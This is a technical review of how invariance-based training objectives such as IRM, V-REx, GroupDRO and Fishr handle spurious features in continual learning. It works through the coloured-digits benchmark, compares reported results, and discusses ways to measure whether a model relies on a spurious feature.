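# Out-of-distribution generalisation methods in continual learning, and whether they remove spurious correlations

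## Spurious features and learning from a stream

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the study of how models perform on data unlike their training data. Models often fail on such data because they rely on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not in the data they are later used on. Continual learning studies models that train on tasks or domains one after another, with little or no access to earlier data. Researchers designed most remedies for spurious features to work on data that are all available at once, while most work on continual learning has concentrated on forgetting. Since about 2020, a fairly small literature has tried to combine the two fields.

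### Why ordinary training picks up spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand in green pasture, and most of the camels stand in desert. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it has learned to classify pictures by their landscape.

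Nothing went wrong with the optimisation. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model f with the lowest average loss over the n available examples:

R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The average covers all examples from every environment. An environment, or domain, is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as photographs from one country. No term in the formula distinguishes features that will keep predicting the label from those that will stop, so the model uses green pasture if doing so lowers the average loss.

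Arjovsky and colleagues also give a small regression example. A variable X₁ with variance σ² causes the target Y, with added noise that also has variance σ². A second variable X₂ is an effect of Y, with added noise of variance 1. Least squares on both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). At σ² = 10 the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and at σ² = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. X₂ gets almost all the weight because it predicts Y with less noise. If something later disturbs X₂, the predictions can be wrong by any amount. A regression on X₁ alone has the coefficient 1 for every value of σ², so X₁ is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

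The weight on X₂ changed from 0.91 to 0.95 between the two environments, which is the only evidence in the training data that X₂ is unreliable. Pooling the environments hides this change. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers routinely pool data in this way. The original NIST handwriting came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the MNIST digit set shuffled it so that the training and test data had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling is the experimenter's choice, and it discards the information about which properties are stable.

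### The coloured digits

The same paper introduced the test problem that much of the later work reuses or adapts. Arjovsky and colleagues took the MNIST digits and gave 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

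These percentages determine the accuracy of some simple rules. A model that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85%, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in all three. The table compares these figures with the results of two networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained.

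| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Coin toss (calculated) | 50 | 50 |
| Network trained with ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network trained with ERM on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

In the pooled training data, combining shape and colour is no more accurate than using colour alone. The two point to different labels on 32.5% of the images, with colour right on 21.25% of all images and shape on 11.25%, so the best policy is to follow colour every time. No rule based on the two can beat 85% on fresh data from the training environments, so the ERM network's 87.4% on its own training images includes some memorised label flips. Its test score of 17.1% is above the 10% that colour alone would give, so shape had some influence, though not much. The network that saw only grey digits came within about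 two points of the 75% shape-only score, so that score is a realistic target.

A test score near 50% can come from a model that has learned nothing or from one that still relies heavily on colour. For example, a model that followed colour on a random 38% of the test images and shape on the rest would score 50%, the same as random guessing. The training score helps to distinguish the two cases.

### Continual learning and forgetting

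The discussion so far assumed that both training environments were in memory together, but in continual learning they arrive one after the other. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream whose distribution changes over time, where new learning should add to old knowledge and not overwrite it.

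Neural networks learn poorly from a stream of tasks. Training on a new task moves the parameters towards values that suit it, and usually away from those that suited the old one. Performance on the old task then drops fast, a problem known since the late 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the cause. Training on the stream without protection against forgetting is called fine-tuning. Joint training, on all the data at once, is the usual upper reference for performance.

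Protecting a network's old knowledge (stability) leaves it less able to learn new things (plasticity), so a method has to balance the two. Average accuracy can hide which of the two a method favours, because a model that scores 100% on an old task and 0% on a new one has the same average as a model that does the reverse.

The problem's difficulty depends on the information the model is given at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings, and a version of MNIST split into five tasks of two digits each can be used for all three.

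- In *task-incremental* learning the model knows which task an image belongs to. Told that the image comes from the first pair, it only has to choose between 0 and 1.
- In *domain-incremental* learning the question stays the same while the inputs change. The model has to say whether a digit is even or odd, without being told which pair it came from.
- In *class-incremental* learning the model has to choose among all ten digits, including digits that never appeared in the same task.

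The coloured digits are a domain-incremental problem when the environments arrive one at a time, because the two labels stay the same and only the strength of the correlation between colour and label changes.

### Three common protections

**Weight regularisation** adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered earlier. The standard example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare to a set of springs tying each parameter to its old value. While the network learns a new task, it minimises

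L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, and λ sets the weight of old tasks relative to the new one. Fᵢ, the stiffness of the spring, is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's output changes when that parameter moves slightly. EWC is still a common baseline. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested it on the split digits in the task-incremental setting, where it raised the final average accuracy from 85.4% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs split in the same way, the best version of EWC reached 84.9%, compared with 69.5% without EWC.

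Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, argues that if the old solution relied on a spurious feature, the weights that carry it will have high Fisher values, so the penalty will preserve that reliance.

**Replay** keeps a small buffer of earlier examples and mixes them into current training, so the network minimises the loss on new and stored examples together. This approximates joint training with less memory and computation. It still needs memory for the buffer and computation for the repeated training, but fairly small amounts of replay can be enough because keeping a skill usually takes less training than acquiring it. Replay also lets the learner train on examples from several environments at once, which matters a good deal for methods that compare environments.

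**Separate parameters for each task** prevent forgetting by design. *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), an early example, adds a new column of parameters for each task and freezes the old ones. Connections from the old columns let the new column reuse their features. The model grows with every task. Selecting the right column also requires knowing which task an input belongs to, so the approach fits the task-incremental setting best. On a domain-incremental stream such as the coloured digits, the environment each image came from would first have to be inferred.

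### Features that predict only for a while

A stream adds a kind of misleading feature that pooled data do not have. Lesort calls a feature discriminative for a class in a dataset when it correlates much more strongly with that class than with any other. He classifies features by where they are discriminative: within a single task, over the whole stream, or in the test data.

| Kind of feature | Within one task | Over the whole stream | In the test data |
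|---|---|---|---|
| Good | yes | yes | yes |
| Spurious | yes | yes | no |
| Local | yes | unknown | unknown |
| Local spurious | yes | no | no |

*Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) gives an example of a local spurious feature. A model first sees blue cars and yellow bikes, then yellow cars and blue bikes. Colour perfectly separates cars from bikes within each task, but it is useless over the two tasks together and on test data that contain cars and bikes of both colours.

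The "local" row describes the learner's position partway through the stream. The learner can test whether a feature works on the current data, but not whether it will work over the whole stream, because the rest of the data has not arrived.

Not all of Lesort's good features are invariant. The shape of a coloured digit is both good and invariant. But a feature that predicted the label 90% of the time in one environment, 80% in another and 70% at test time would count as good on any reasonable reading of his table, and it would not be invariant, since its relation to the label changes. A method that requires invariance would discard this useful feature.

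The distinction between spurious and local spurious features matters more, because they call for different remedies. Training on all the data together removes the reliance on a local spurious feature. Once blue cars, yellow cars, blue bikes and yellow bikes are in memory together, colour no longer helps ERM lower the loss. Lesort therefore calls replay a trivial solution, though a resource-intensive one. Colour in the coloured digits is an ordinary spurious feature. It predicts the label in each training environment and in the two pooled, so even with all the data in memory, ERM would still end up near 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test. Joint training, the usual upper reference in continual learning, can therefore be a very poor standard for such features.

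Local spurious features can also pass for forgetting. Suppose a model fine-tunes on the second pair of vehicles and learns that yellow means car. Tested again on the first pair, it gets every image wrong. An experimenter would probably record total forgetting, yet the model never had a usable notion of a car to forget. (The phrase "spurious forgetting" means something else in work on language models, where Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, use it for knowledge that seems lost after further training but is still stored and recoverable.)

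Whether a learner can safely drop features that disappear depends on a further distinction of Lesort's, between fully observable streams, where the good features are always visible, and partially observable streams, where they are not. The coloured digits are fully observable, since every image in every environment shows the shape of a digit, so it is safe to drop a feature that fades. In a partially observable stream, a feature that disappears may be either good or spurious. For example, a model might learn to separate vehicles from animals, with cars against deer in one task and ships against frogs in the next. Wheels predict "vehicle" perfectly in the first task and are absent from the second, but they are still a good feature for cars. Replay helps because the model continues to see wheels in stored images of cars. Even a feature that is spurious for some classes can be useful for others,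 as colour often is, and then the model cannot discard it altogether.

### Two opposed expectations

There are respectable reasons to think that a stream should make spurious features easier to remove, and respectable reasons to think the opposite.

One hope is that learning from a stream will help a model discard spurious features, because real-world data arrive in order and spurious correlations tend to drift as conditions change. *Learning Causal Models Online* (Javed, White and Bengio, 2020) defines a feature as spurious if the expected label, given that the feature is present, differs between distant points in time. A learner that keeps updating could notice this drift, but shuffling the data would destroy the evidence. Lesort starts from a similar hope, that a spurious feature found at one point in the stream will not last and that later data will let the model correct itself.

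The pessimistic view is that the learner never sees data from before and after a change together. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) points out that invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, assumes access to all environments at once. It contrasts this with a shared model that receives patient records from one hospital after another. *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2026) adds that continual learning methods aim at good performance on the domains already seen, which encourages shortcuts that work within each domain and fail on a new one. A shortcut learned in one task may also affect others. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) gives the example of a model that learns to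 separate young faces from old ones over three tasks, where only the middle task links being male with being old. After that task, the model may call young men old in the earlier and later tasks too.

In the coloured-digits example, colour predicts the label better than shape within the 90% environment, and its relation to the label is constant there. Colour is still the better predictor when the 80% environment arrives, so the current loss never favours switching to shape. The only evidence against colour comes from comparing the present 80% with the past 90%, and most of the data needed for that comparison are gone.

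Javed and colleagues tested nearly this case. Their learner received the digit's identity and colour as ready-made features, and the agreement between colour and label switched between 80% and 90% with a probability of 0.01% at each step, or about a hundred times over one million steps. An ordinary online learner, updating on the most recent example, finished with scores of 85.03% under its training conditions and 10.01% where the colour relation was reversed, almost exactly the colour-only scores. It still relied on colour after all these switches, so a method has to be built to use the order of the data if it is to benefit from it.

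## Training objectives that aim to ignore spurious features

Most objectives that try to stop a model from using spurious features have the same shape. They keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty that grows when some quantity differs between environments:

Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · (penalty for differences between environments)

Rₑ(f) is the risk (average loss) of the model f in environment e. The user chooses the weight λ, and λ = 0 gives ERM. The methods differ mainly in which quantity they compare.

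The methods are easier to compare on a simplified version of the coloured digits. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) replaced each image with two bits, X₁ for its shape and X₂ for its colour. Both bits and the label Y take the values −1 and +1. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training environments, so the average of X₁Y is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The average of X₂Y is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. The worked examples below use these numbers and, except when counting errors, the squared loss ½(f − Y)².

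### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a featuriser Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top of it. Arjovsky and colleagues state it as a problem with two levels:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e

Features satisfy the constraint if, with the features held fixed, retraining the classifier on any single environment would not improve it in that environment. Features that include colour violate the constraint, because the best weight on colour is higher in the 90% environment than in the 80% one. For the squared loss and cross-entropy, satisfying the constraint means that the expected label, given the features, is the same in every environment.

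Solving this exactly is expensive, since each candidate Φ requires a separate optimisation in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · |∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)|² at w = 1 ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in environment e. If the gradient is zero in every environment, rescaling would not lower the loss in any of them.

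In the two-bit example, a model that uses only colour predicts c·X₂ for some weight c. Its gradients in the two environments are c(c − 0.6) and c(c − 0.8), which are both zero only when c = 0. The best weight for the pooled data is 0.7, which gives gradients of 0.07 and −0.07 and a penalty of 0.0098. The shape-only prediction 0.5·X₁ has no penalty, but its total loss over the two environments is 0.75, compared with 0.51 for colour with c = 0.7. When the penalty is multiplied by λ and added to the loss, the shape-only prediction has a lower total than every colour-only prediction once λ exceeds about 25.

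A related method, invariant risk minimisation games, replaces the single classifier with an ensemble. Alesiani and colleagues describe it as a game in which each environment has one member of the ensemble, which is trained to minimise the risk in that environment.

### Matching risks

Risk extrapolation drops the classifier test and compares the losses directly. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, call their simplest version V-REx:

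Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f))

A model that relies on colour has a lower loss in environments where colour is more reliable, so its risks differ and the variance term penalises it. To compute this term, V-REx needs only the risk in each environment. Training with V-REx may well raise the loss in the environment where the model does best, because that is one way to make the risks equal.

Equal risks are the wrong target when one environment is noisier than another, since even a perfect invariant model does worse on noisier data. On synthetic regression problems of this kind, Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx performed poorly and IRM succeeded. V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of digits or colours also differed between environments, but it was still hard to tune. In a random search over 340 settings, at strong imbalance, V-REx beat chance in 2% to 24% of trials, depending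 on the kind of imbalance, and IRM never did. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) proposed a slightly different penalty, based on the square root of the variance, and a theory-based way to choose its weight.

### Matching features and gradients

An older family of methods tries to make the features look alike in every environment. CORAL compares their means μ and covariance matrices C. For two environments the penalty is, up to scaling,

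‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖²

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distributions through a similarity function k, usually a Gaussian:

MMD² = E k(z, z′) + E k(u, u′) − 2 E k(z, u)

The features z and z′ come from one environment, and u and u′ from the other. The result is near zero when features from different environments are as similar to each other as features from the same environment.

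Neither penalty uses the label, so both fail in the two-bit example. Half the digits are red and half are green in both environments, so a model that keeps only colour has a penalty of zero. A model that keeps both bits has a higher penalty, because the covariance of shape and colour is 0.3 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. The penalty would lead this model to drop one of the two bits, and the ordinary loss would make it drop shape.

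Matching features separately within each class avoids this, because 80% of a class's digits have its usual colour in one environment and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues agree that class-by-class matching could in principle solve the coloured digits problem, but add that it would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments, because the distribution of the invariant feature would then change too.

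Other methods compare gradients. ANDMask, which Parascandolo and colleagues proposed in 2020, computes the gradient g of each parameter j separately in each of the m environments. It updates the parameter only if enough of the signs agree:

|Σₑ sign(gₑⱼ)| / m ≥ τ

The AND-mask sets a weight's update to zero unless its gradients have the same sign across environments. This blocks features that help in one environment and hurt in another, but colour helps in both. In the two-bit example, the gradients of the colour weight are c − 0.6 and c − 0.8. Both are negative until c reaches 0.6, so colour gets a substantial weight before the mask stops it. *SAND-mask* (2021) refines this idea.

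Fishr, by Rame and colleagues (2022), compares how much the gradients vary from example to example. It computes the variance vₑ of the classifier's gradients over the examples of each environment, and penalises distance from the average v̄:

(λ/m) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v̄‖²

For the colour weight, the variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 in one environment and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 in the other. For the shape weight, it is 0.75 in both. Fishr therefore penalises colour but not shape. It requires computing a gradient for every example, though usually only in the last layer.

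### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) changes the weights of the data instead of adding a penalty. It minimises the largest of the group risks:

minimise over θ: max_g R_g(θ)

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues (2019) gives each group a weight q_g, starting with equal weights, and alternates two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η·R_g(θ)), then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
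2. Update the model with the weighted gradient: θ ← θ − α Σ_g q_g ∇R_g(θ).

Groups with higher losses gain weight at a rate set by η. If two groups have losses of 1 and 0 and η is 0.1, ten updates raise the weight of the higher-loss group from 50% to 73%.

The definition allows a group to be a whole environment or a combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature. The example below compares these two choices with ERM and V-REx, using error rates as the risks. A colour-only rule has an error rate of 0.20 in one environment and 0.10 in the other, and a shape-only rule has an error rate of 0.25 in both.

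| Objective | Colour only | Shape only | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (mean error) | 0.15 | 0.25 | colour |
| Mean error + 20 × variance | 0.20 | 0.25 | colour |
| Mean error + 40 × variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | tie |
| Mean error + 100 × variance | 0.40 | 0.25 | shape |
| GroupDRO over environments | 0.20 | 0.25 | colour |
| GroupDRO over label-and-colour groups | 1.00 | 0.25 | shape |

The two colour errors lie 0.05 on either side of their mean, so their variance is 0.0025. The colour rule's mean error is 0.10 lower than the other rule's, and the penalty cancels this advantage at a weight of 0.10/0.0025 = 40. With the sum of the risks in place of the mean, as in the V-REx formula above, the threshold is 80. A penalty weight below the threshold does not change which rule has the lower objective.

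GroupDRO over environments fails for a different reason. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions, a solution of worst-case training is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the groups' losses. Here the groups are the two environments, and under any weighting of them, colour agrees with the label on 80% to 90% of the data and shape on only 75%, so shape is never the better predictor.

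The four label-and-colour groups allow other weighted averages. A rule based on colour is wrong on every example in the two minority groups, where colour disagrees with the label, and right on every example in the other two. A rule based on shape is wrong on a quarter of the examples in each group, so it becomes the better rule once the minority groups have more than 25% of the total weight. They make up 15% of the pooled data, but weighting the four groups equally gives them 50%. At equal weights, colour carries no information about the label, so no rule can bring the worst group's error below 25%. The same algorithm on the same data therefore learns to use colour or shape depending on how the groups are defined.

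Krueger and colleagues ran the environment version on the coloured digits. It scored 22.3% in the test environment, little better than ERM's 17.1%, while V-REx scored 68.7% and IRM 66.9%. The V-REx and IRM scores should be read with caution, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by using the test environment, and V-REx reused those settings.

To form label-and-colour groups, someone must know the spurious feature in advance and record its value for each training example. Qiao and Low (2024) point out in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that this information is usually harder to get than environment labels.

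### Compression and gradient starvation

The information-bottleneck methods add a preference for simple features. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) introduced IB-ERM, which penalises the entropy H of the features:

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) + γ · H(Φ(X))

In practice, the variance of the features serves as a proxy for their entropy. IB-IRM also adds the IRM penalty. The entropy penalty is meant to address a weakness of IRM when the invariant features already determine the label, as an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow. If the background also looks stable in every training environment, the invariance test cannot reject it. Penalising extra information at least discourages the model from storing the background alongside the shape.

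*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) refines this by penalising the entropy of the features given the label. The coloured digits violate its theory's assumption that invariant features vary less within a class than spurious ones do. In the pooled data, shape has an entropy of 0.81 bits given the label and colour only 0.61, so the penalty favours colour. Without conditioning on the label, each has an entropy of exactly one bit, so plain compression favours neither.

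Spectral decoupling deals with a problem in the dynamics of training. Under cross-entropy, an example's pull on the model shrinks as the model becomes confident about it. At a logit (the raw output before it becomes a probability) of 0, the size of this pull is 0.5, and at a correct logit of 4 it is 0.018. If an easy feature such as colour makes most examples confident early on, little gradient remains for learning shape. Researchers call this gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) analysed it formally and proposed spectral decoupling, which penalises large logits ŷ:

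Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ŷᵢ²

The penalty keeps the model from becoming too confident, so it can continue to learn other features. It needs no environment labels, but it does not distinguish spurious features from others. In the two-bit example, with unlimited data and a heavy penalty, colour still gets about twice the weight of shape. Any benefit on the coloured digits would therefore have to come from how training proceeds on a finite sample.

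### What each objective needs

The objectives make different demands on the data, and the differences matter a good deal when environments arrive one at a time.

| Objective | Labels it needs besides the class | Effect if only one environment is present |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, IRMv1 | environment | colour can pass the test |
| V-REx | environment | penalty is zero |
| CORAL, MMD, Fishr | environment | penalty is zero |
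| ANDMask | environment | mask blocks nothing |
| GroupDRO over environments | environment | same as ERM |
| GroupDRO over label-and-colour groups | spurious feature | still works if all groups occur |
| IB-ERM, spectral decoupling | none | unchanged |

IRMv1 is the least obvious case because its penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each environment, which could be computed one after another. The penalty rules out colour only if the same parameters have to satisfy both environments. A colour weight of 0.6 has no penalty in the 80% environment alone, and neither does a weight of 0.8 in the 90% environment alone.

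### Comparisons with well-tuned ERM

Joint training results give a rough upper bound on how well a streaming version of the same objective can perform. The comparisons here date from 2020 to 2024.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, each divided into several domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all the domains but one, tested on the remaining one, and averaged the results over the choice of test domain. They compared nine methods using the same networks, data augmentation and number of randomly chosen hyperparameter settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

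They wanted to know how useful such methods are in realistic settings, so they first had to decide how to choose hyperparameters, such as λ, when the test domain is supposed to be unseen. Under one rule, they picked the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Under another, which they call an oracle and do not regard as a valid benchmark, they used data from the test domain. The table gives accuracies in per cent under both rules.

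| Method | Coloured digits, training-domain choice | Seven-dataset average, training-domain choice | Coloured digits, oracle | Seven-dataset average, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 66.0 | 70.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO over domains | 52.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 67.2 | 57.6 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 51.8 | 66.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since *SAND-mask* reports a later run in which ERM scored 66.6% and 68.7%. Krueger and colleagues then tested V-REx on four of the datasets with training-domain selection, and it also performed about as well as ERM.

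The 52% on coloured digits is an average of three cases, so it does not show that the model is guessing. In two cases, the training data include the reversed environment, so colour agrees with the label only about half the time overall. ERM then has to use shape and can reach about 75%. In the third case, the reversed environment is the test, and a colour rule scores 10%. The average of these three scores is 53%. If the first two cases reach 75%, IRM's oracle score of 70.2% corresponds to about 61% in the third, and ERM's 58.5% to about 26%. IRM can therefore remove much of the reliance on colour, provided that it is tuned with data in which colour is misleading.

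Training-domain selection almost inevitably removes this advantage, because held-out data from the training environments contain the same correlation. A colour model scores about 85% on these data and a perfect shape model only 75%, so selection discards the models that the penalty was meant to produce. *Conditional entropy minimization* tuned each method on the training environments of the original coloured digits, and test accuracy was 17.2% for ERM, 16.5% for IRM, 17.7% for IB-ERM, 18.4% for IB-IRM and 17.5% for the paper's own method. On another version of the digits, with ten classes and ten colours, the same tuning gave 60.3% for ERM, 61.5% for IRM, 71.8% for both bottleneck methods and 85.7% for the paper's own method. So the bottleneck can help, but it did not on the original digits, where colour predicts the label better than shape does.

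DomainBed is weaker evidence against these methods as remedies for spurious features than its averages suggest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except the coloured digits, a change of domain alters how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. A model that fails to recognise cartoons after training on photographs may not be relying on a spurious feature. They also acknowledge that competing methods might improve on ERM with better techniques. The selection problem is harder to dismiss, because anyone who uses these penalties has to choose a value for λ.

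### Theoretical limits of IRM

Even with better tuning, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can rely on spurious features if there are too few training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which the label determines the averages of some invariant features and d spurious ones, and the spurious averages change between environments. With a linear featuriser, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than d environments, but it relies on spurious features if there are d or fewer and the spurious averages are linearly independent.

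The reason is that several unstable features can add up to one that looks stable. With few environments, there are enough spurious features to mix them so that the best classifier weight on the mixture is the same in each environment. The mixture then passes IRM's test and lowers the training loss, so including it improves the objective even though the mixture can fail in a new environment.

By this count the coloured digits are an easy case, with two environments and one spurious feature, while real images may have very many spurious features. *Conditional entropy minimization* includes a synthetic linear problem that fits the pattern. With six environments, IRM scored 86% and ERM 67%, though with large variation between runs. Both scored 52% with three environments.

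For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and all features everywhere else. Almost all training examples lie in the first region, so its IRM penalty is tiny. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ERM predictor on nearly every example, and if the spurious correlations are reversed there, it can be wrong almost every time. The result extends to related penalties, including the variance of risks. It proves that the objective cannot reliably distinguish this predictor from a truly invariant one, but it does not prove that gradient descent would find the constructed predictor.

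Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1's constraint can fail even with only two features. They kept the shape and colour bits but made shape more reliable, with an error rate of 0.1, against 0.2 and 0.25 for colour in training. The exact form of IRM still discards colour. But the IRMv1 constraint, which checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, also allows a solution that uses colour and has a lower training loss. In a test environment where colour's error rate rises to 0.9, the losses were 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the IRMv1 constraint.

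Raising λ increased the reliance on colour in this example, and adding more environments of the same kind did not help. All three predictors still classify every example by its shape, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in how much colour affects their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images with these error rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

They also showed that small sampling errors can break an exact constraint. With three environments whose error rates were exactly right, the constraint led to the shape predictor. When those rates shifted by at most half a percentage point, about what a finite sample might produce, the only remaining solution was to predict zero for everything. A moderate λ avoids this collapse, but there is no principled way to choose it.

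### Where the gains on coloured digits come from

Qiao and Low offer a different explanation of why IRM and V-REx do well on the coloured digits when tuned favourably. A quarter of the labels in that problem are flipped at random. A large network can memorise the flipped examples, and the amount it has to memorise affects which feature it uses.

Suppose a spurious feature matches the true label on a fraction γ of n examples, and a fraction η of the labels are flipped. A model that uses the invariant feature has to memorise the ηn flipped examples. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more. For 1,000 examples with γ = 0.99, this is 10 extra examples without label noise and 5 with 25% noise, so noise reduces the extra memorisation that the spurious feature requires. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, so the model can end up relying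 on the spurious feature if that feature is also simpler to learn.

IRMv1 makes flipped labels hard to memorise, through a mechanism that has little to do with comparing environments. Qiao and Low rewrote its gradient as the ERM gradient times a factor that depends on the logit. With a large λ, the factor turns negative once the model becomes confident about an example, and training then lowers that confidence, an effect similar to that of spectral decoupling. V-REx has a similar property. GroupDRO only slows memorisation, and after 20,000 training steps with 25% noise it had memorised the flipped labels much as ERM had.

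The experiments support part of this account. On coloured digits, ERM was competitive with the other methods when there was little label noise, but fell further behind as noise increased. On real images, the other methods' advantage disappeared. One test used bird photographs in which the background correlates with the type of bird, and divided them into two environments with slightly different correlations. Without added noise, accuracy on the worst group was 81.5% for ERM, 82.6% for GroupDRO, 78.5% for IRM and 78.3% for V-REx. With 10% of the labels flipped, the figures were 64.6%, 65.6%, 63.3% and 66.6%, in the same order. No method was consistently best across the datasets and noise levels.

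This may be partly because the environments were too similar. The strength of the spurious correlation differed between them by less than two percentage points, compared with ten in the coloured digits. In the worked example, a two-point difference would reduce the variance of the colour-only errors by a factor of 25, and the penalty weight would have to rise by the same factor to compensate.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trace the difficulty to an earlier stage of training. They proved for a small convolutional network that ERM learns invariant and spurious features at the same time, and learns the spurious ones faster if they correlate more strongly with the label. They also proved that IRMv1, starting from scratch, does not learn new features, and in their account it mostly changes how much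 the model uses the features it already has. This would explain why results on the coloured digits depend heavily on how long the network trains with ERM before the penalty begins.

To give invariance methods richer features to start from, Chen and colleagues train the network in rounds. In each round, they separate the examples that the model gets right from those it gets wrong, train on the second set to force the network to learn new features, and keep training on the first to retain the old ones. They report that starting from these richer features improved several invariance methods on coloured digits and on six datasets of real-world shifts. If they are right, the features learned in ordinary training limit how well an invariance penalty can work, and a network that never learned shape cannot rely on it when the penalty removes colour.

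## How reliance on a spurious feature is measured

A wrong answer on a test image can mean that the model followed the spurious feature or never learned the good one. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these causes, so researchers use several more specific measures. The table gives the percentage scores that four simple rules would get on the coloured digits. The flip rate is the share of correct predictions that become wrong when only the colour changes.

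| Rule (calculated) | Accuracy, colour reversed | Accuracy, colour removed | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 10 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Colour only, opposite direction | 90 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Same answer every time | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that ignores shape gets the best score in the first column, and a rule that ignores the image gets a perfect flip rate.

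### Reversing or removing the feature

A model that relies on the spurious feature does worse than guessing on a test set where the correlation is reversed. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports this for ERM when the spurious correlation in training was extreme. In the same study, a model trained on the reversed environment itself scored exceptionally well, but it relied completely on the reversed correlation. The same thing can happen on a stream if a late domain reverses the correlation, because fine-tuning may teach the model the opposite colour rule. Testing the model with the correlation in both directions would reveal this.

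Removing the feature gives a more direct comparison:

gap = accuracy with the feature − accuracy without it

Lesort added small coloured squares to photographs so that the colour identified the class. After training on one task, a network classified test images with the squares almost perfectly, but its performance was close to random on images without them. A small gap in performance can arise by chance, so *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) counts a shortcut as learned only if the difference is statistically significant.

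Removing a feature can also change more than that feature. A model that has never seen a grey digit may fail on one because it looks unfamiliar. A gap of zero does not rule out reliance either, since a feature can help with one class and hurt with another.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any label-and-feature group g:

WGA(f) = min_g Acc_g(f)

This measure shows failures that an average hides, such as the colour rule's errors in the minority groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses it even when some groups never occur in training.

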